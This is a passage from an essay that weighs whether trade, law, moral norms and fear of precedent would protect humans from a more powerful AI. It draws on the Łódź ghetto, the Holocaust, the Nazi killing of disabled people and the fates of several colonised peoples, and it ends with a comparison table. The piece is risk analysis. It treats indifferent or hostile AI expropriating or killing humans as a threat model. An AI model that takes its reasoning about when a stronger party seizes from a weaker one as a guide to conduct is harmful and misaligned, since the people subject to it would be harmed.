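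Useful work sometimes delayed death. Jews in the Łódź ghetto made uniforms and other supplies, and the ghetto lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland. The Germans then sent most of the remaining inhabitants to Auschwitz. Many Germans also gained from the persecution. The historian Götz Aly argues in *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (2005) that stolen Jewish property helped to pay for the war and for benefits at home. But the Germans could have taken the property without killing its owners, and the killing deprived them of badly needed workers during a labour shortage.

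The simple prediction assumes that *m*, the weight given to leaving the minority alone, is zero. For the Nazi leadership, *m* was strongly negative, so they were willing to give up trade and spend resources to destroy people who posed no threat. Arguments that an attack would leave the majority worse off cannot protect a minority from people who want the attack for its own sake.

Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology and says that this is not what people usually fear from AI. That is fair, since the paperclip maximiser is indifferent to humans rather than hostile. But the Holocaust still counts against his suggestion that total expropriation mostly happens between groups that do not share a legal system. German Jews had been equal citizens since 1871. They used the same courts as other Germans, owned shares in the same companies and had fought in the same army. The Nazi government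 used that legal system to define who was Jewish, take away their citizenship and register their property for seizure.

Jews made up less than 1% of Germany's population in 1933, and most other Germans had no reason to think they could ever be classed as Jewish. The regime's murder of disabled people provoked a different reaction. In August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, warned in a sermon that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe once old or ill, and wounded soldiers might be next. Hitler halted the gassing of patients later that month, after about 70,000 deaths.

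Historians disagree about how much the protest achieved, because the planners had already reached their original target and staff went on killing patients in secret by starvation and drugs. The protest still supports part of the argument from precedent, since any German could become disabled and many had disabled relatives. No bishop made a comparable public protest against the deportation of the Jews.

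### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with the Amish and with the Muslim traders Jha studied. The entries are rough judgements, and a few contrasting cases cannot show how often each protection works. "Law" means rules that people with power actually enforced on the minority's behalf, and "norms" means moral restraint among the stronger group.

| Minority | Cost of taking | Trade or useful work | Fear of precedent | Law | Norms | What happened |
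|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims in India's medieval ports | Moderate, as many had Muslim rulers | Strong and hard to replace | Unclear | Some | Grew alongside trade | Survived, with fewer riots than elsewhere |
| Jews in Frankfurt around 1600 | Low | Strong while the city needed revenue | Weak | Separate and revocable | Weak | Survived, despite expulsion in 1614 |
| Amish | Low | Some | Some, as other faiths rely on religious freedom | Strong | Strong | Survived with much autonomy |
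| Aboriginal Tasmanians | High until they surrendered | Little | None visible | Almost none | Some protest | Most died and lost their land; descendants survive |
| Moriori | Almost none | Labour, taken by enslavement | None visible | None in 1835 | None visible | Most died and lost their land; descendants survive |
| Cherokee | Moderate | Some | Weak among white citizens | Strong on paper, not enforced | Strong but outvoted | Thousands died; kept their identity and government but lost their homeland |
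| Disabled people in Nazi Germany | Low | Little | Strong | None in practice | Open protest | About 70,000 killed before the halt, and many more afterwards |
| Jews under Nazi rule | Low | Considerable, but overridden | Weak | Withdrawn | Too weak to stop it | About six million murdered; survivors rebuilt communities, many of them abroad |
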